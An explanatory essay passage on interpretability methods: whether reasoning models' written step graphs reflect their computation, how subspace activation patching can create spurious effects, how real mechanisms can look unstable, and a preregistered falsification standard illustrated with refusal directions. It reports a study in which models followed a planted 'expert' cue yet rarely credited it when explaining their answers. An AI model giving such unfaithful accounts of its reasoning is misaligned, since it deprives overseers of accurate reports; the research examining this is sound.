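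Two models can be compared by counting how often each combination of step, arrow and step occurs in their texts, then measuring the distance between the two distributions, where 0 means identical. Two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, were 0.083 apart, while the corresponding reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were only 0.010 apart. The same automatic annotator labelled all of the texts, so its labelling biases don't easily explain why the reasoning models were closer together.

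Lee and colleagues tested whether these shared graphs show how reasoning models reach their answers. They applied a method from Bogdan and colleagues to QwQ's solutions to competition maths problems. They hid one step from the model and measured how much this changed its predictions for the words of a later step. If the arrows in the text follow the causal dependencies, hiding a step should mostly affect the steps it points to.

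The measured effects predicted the arrows better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that links each step to its nearest steps. Nearby steps tend to affect each other and to have arrows between them, which could account for most of the agreement.

The mismatch may arise because the written relations differ from the model's actual computation, or because hiding a step is a poor way to measure its influence. Suppose a model writes "The user wants to hurt a dog" and repeats this just before it declines. Even if its decision depends on recognising the harm, hiding the first statement would change little, because the model can still read the repetition.

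This uncertainty also affects the paper's finding that 79.6% of the reasoning models' incorrect steps had no path to the final answer. Lee and colleagues describe these errors as unused, but the paths consist of arrows in the text, and an incorrect step without such a path could still have influenced the answer. The graph is therefore not a good reason for anyone monitoring a model's reasoning for mistakes to ignore these steps.

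### Patching through a path the model doesn't normally use

Interventions can rule out features that only accompany a behaviour, but they can also create an effect that doesn't occur in an ordinary run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction in a layer's activations.

In a made-up example, a layer outputs two numbers, *a* and *b*. The value of *a* is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but no later layer uses it. The value of *b* is 0 for every request, and the refusal score is 8 × *b*. The *a* direction is *disconnected* from the output. The *b* direction is *dormant*, meaning that changing it would change the output, but it normally doesn't vary.

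Copying the whole layer from a poisoning request into a run on a feeding request changes (0, 0) to (1, 0). The refusal score stays at 0, as it should, because the model doesn't use this layer to decide. Now suppose the researcher patches only the diagonal direction **v** = (1, 1)/√2. The formula for patching from request *A* into request *B* is

$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_B + (\mathbf{v}^\top \text{act}_A - \mathbf{v}^\top \text{act}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

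The two projections differ by 1/√2, so the patch adds (1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5). The dormant number is now 0.5, which gives a refusal score of 4. The information about harm came from the disconnected direction, but the dormant direction changed the refusal score. The patch created the connection between the two, though the researcher might conclude that the layer represents harm and that the model uses this representation.

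MLP blocks have many disconnected directions, meaning directions along which changes have no effect on later layers. In GPT-2 small, each block maps 3,072 hidden values to only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes the order of the two names in the indirect object task. They found one in an MLP layer that, according to earlier analysis, contributes almost nothing to the task. Much of the direction's effect disappeared when they removed its disconnected part.

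They don't reject the method altogether. In the same task, they found a direction in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds), and further experiments gave evidence that this direction plays a role in the model's computation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They see these cases as facts about how networks distribute information, and argue that the test can reject good explanations. Their example is a tiny network that feeds its input *x* to three hidden units with weights 1, 0 and 1, and combines them into the output with weights 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output, so the direction (0, 0, 1) is a correct explanation. Changing *x* from 1 to 5 and patching along this direction raises the output from 1 to 5. With the disconnected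 part of the direction removed, patching raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect, so the correct explanation would be classed as an illusion under the test.

That result depends on a detail of the calculation. According to a footnote in the reply, Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining direction to length 1, which would make the supposed illusion larger. In this network, rescaling in fact restores the whole effect, because the remaining direction is then the one the output reads. But it also restores the whole effect for (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this example, with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's general point more than its specific one.

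Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The MLP directions in the name task had an IIA of at most 4.2%, so patching them hardly ever changed which name the model chose. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on the fall in the logit difference between the two names, which was 46.7% for one direction but can be large even when the model's choice doesn't change. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may be overfitted and would probably fail on other facts.

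The two groups disagree less about where the name order is. Wu and colleagues also found it in the residual stream, with an IIA of about 70%, and found almost nothing in the MLP blocks.

More recent work examines a measurable question: when does patching part of a layer have a larger effect than patching the whole layer? Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this is common. On the CausalGym benchmark, directions found by distributed alignment search typically score two to three times as high as copying the whole state. They prove that if we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together push the output in the opposite direction.

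In the two-number example, patching the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 changes the refusal score by 4, and patching the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes it by −4. These changes sum to 0, which is the effect of copying the whole layer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the usual objective for training these directions, cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger effects. In six small models, it produced directions at the last state before the output that had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of changing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of changing the entire input, the directions came close to that effect in fourteen models. Inside the network, directions trained with cross-entropy sometimes had an effect in places where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

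Makelov and colleagues propose copying the whole state as a reference, because this involves no training and inserts only values that the network itself produced. The check is sensible and takes little compute, but it doesn't fully settle the dispute, since two parts of a layer could both be real and normally cancel out. They consider this possible but find it implausible that it happens in as many MLP layers as their results would require. A strong effect from a learned direction shows that the direction can control the model, and comparing this effect with that of copying the whole state helps to show whether the model uses that direction.

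### When a real mechanism looks unstable

Strict checks also reject some real mechanisms, because one can turn up in some searches but not others, or show no effect when researchers test its parts.

Redundancy is one cause. If two heads both signal harm, each search may keep a different one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of how to detect both, which works equally well for refusal. In the refusal version, heads A and B each output 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and the model refuses if either outputs 1.

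If we run the model on a harmless request but set head A to 1, the model refuses. A circuit with only B wrongly predicts that it will answer. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, so only the circuit with both heads predicts every result. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to try, especially if a backup becomes active only in certain contexts.

A mechanism can also be spread so widely that no single part seems to matter. In the name task, Wu and colleagues found an IIA of about 48% for the combined output of the attention heads in one layer of GPT-2. Each head on its own had an IIA of 0%, and the two most important heads together had less than 20%. This may be because IIA counts only changes in the model's final choice, so a head that shifts the score without changing that choice doesn't raise IIA. Someone who tested the heads one by one would have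 concluded that the layer doesn't contain the information.

Dependence on context has a similar effect. Suppose a head adds 5 points to the refusal score for requests disguised as stories, which make up 10% of the prompts, and nothing for the rest. Its average effect is 0.5 points. If that is also the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit, the head will appear in roughly half of the resampled circuits. It would appear every time if the researcher analysed the disguised requests separately.

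The translation feature in Gemma 2 shows that a strict rule could reject a real effect. Removing it caused a loss of 5.9 points for English to Chinese, but only 0.5 points for Chinese to English with Chinese instructions. With the feature intact, the model failed to translate 35.6% of the texts in the first setting and only 15.8% in the second, so in the second it may have had other cues to start translating. Requiring a loss of at least one point in every setting would have ruled out the only translation feature identified in Gemma 2.

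### Deciding in advance what would count against a claim

Stable structure may be irrelevant, and a real mechanism may look unstable, so researchers need to decide beforehand which results would count against their explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for this and applies it to a model's explanations of its own answers.

The experiments use multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert chose a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models in the study attributed them to the cue in at most 1.8% of cases. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the cue.

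Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence for such a claim. The standard pairs each with a control that is similar in other respects but contains no information about the variable in question:

| Evidence | Innocent explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | These components matter for all text | Equally important components from the same layers |
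| Patching activations from the answer into the explanation changes it | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue |
| A direction predicts which cue was present | The model stores the cue but doesn't use it | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels |

Only the difference between the real effect and the control's effect counts as evidence. In the three main models, every kind of evidence looked favourable at first, and none passed its control. The strongest case was a direction that predicted the cue with *R*² = 0.95 and had a clearly larger effect than a random direction, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. A fourth model passed one test, though the real and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts, which weakens the result.

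The standard also requires researchers to choose the layer by how well it represents the variable, before they see any effect of intervening there, and to use the final test data only once. If the claim fails the test, they may conclude only that it is "not established", because the model might use the variable through a path they didn't test.

Suppose an engineer claims that a direction *d* in layer 14 represents perceived harm, and that a chat model uses it to decide whether to refuse English requests for instructions. Before looking at the test prompts, the engineer could commit to these conditions (the threshold of 30 points is only an example):

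| Test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Give harmless requests the value of *d* from harmful ones | Refusals rise by less than 30 percentage points |
| Repeat this with a direction fitted to shuffled harm labels, with changes of the same size | The rise isn't reliably smaller |
| Take the value of *d* from harmless prompts that contain violent words | The rise isn't reliably smaller |
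| Copy the whole of layer 14 at the same position | The effect is clearly smaller than that of *d* alone |
| Give harmful requests the value of *d* from harmless ones | Refusals hardly fall |

Suppose *d* raises refusals by 66 points and the shuffled direction raises them by 46. Only the 20-point difference is evidence for the claim, because the other 46 points, about 70% of the effect, have no demonstrated connection with harm. The claim passes this test if the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 12 to 28. It fails if the interval runs from −3 to 43, which includes zero, even though *d* still raises refusals by 66 points.

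The shuffled control can be too strict. If harmful and harmless requests produce very different activations, a direction fitted to shuffled labels will tend to point partly along the harm direction, because most of the variation lies along it. Some of the 46 points could then be a real effect of the harm direction. The engineer could check this by measuring the angle between the two directions.

If violent but harmless prompts work as well as harmful ones, *d* probably represents violent words. If only the last test fails, the model may have another way to detect harm. The engineer can still claim that *d* is sufficient for refusal, but not that it is necessary. If layer 14 fails altogether, the engineer can try layer 15, but only on new test prompts.
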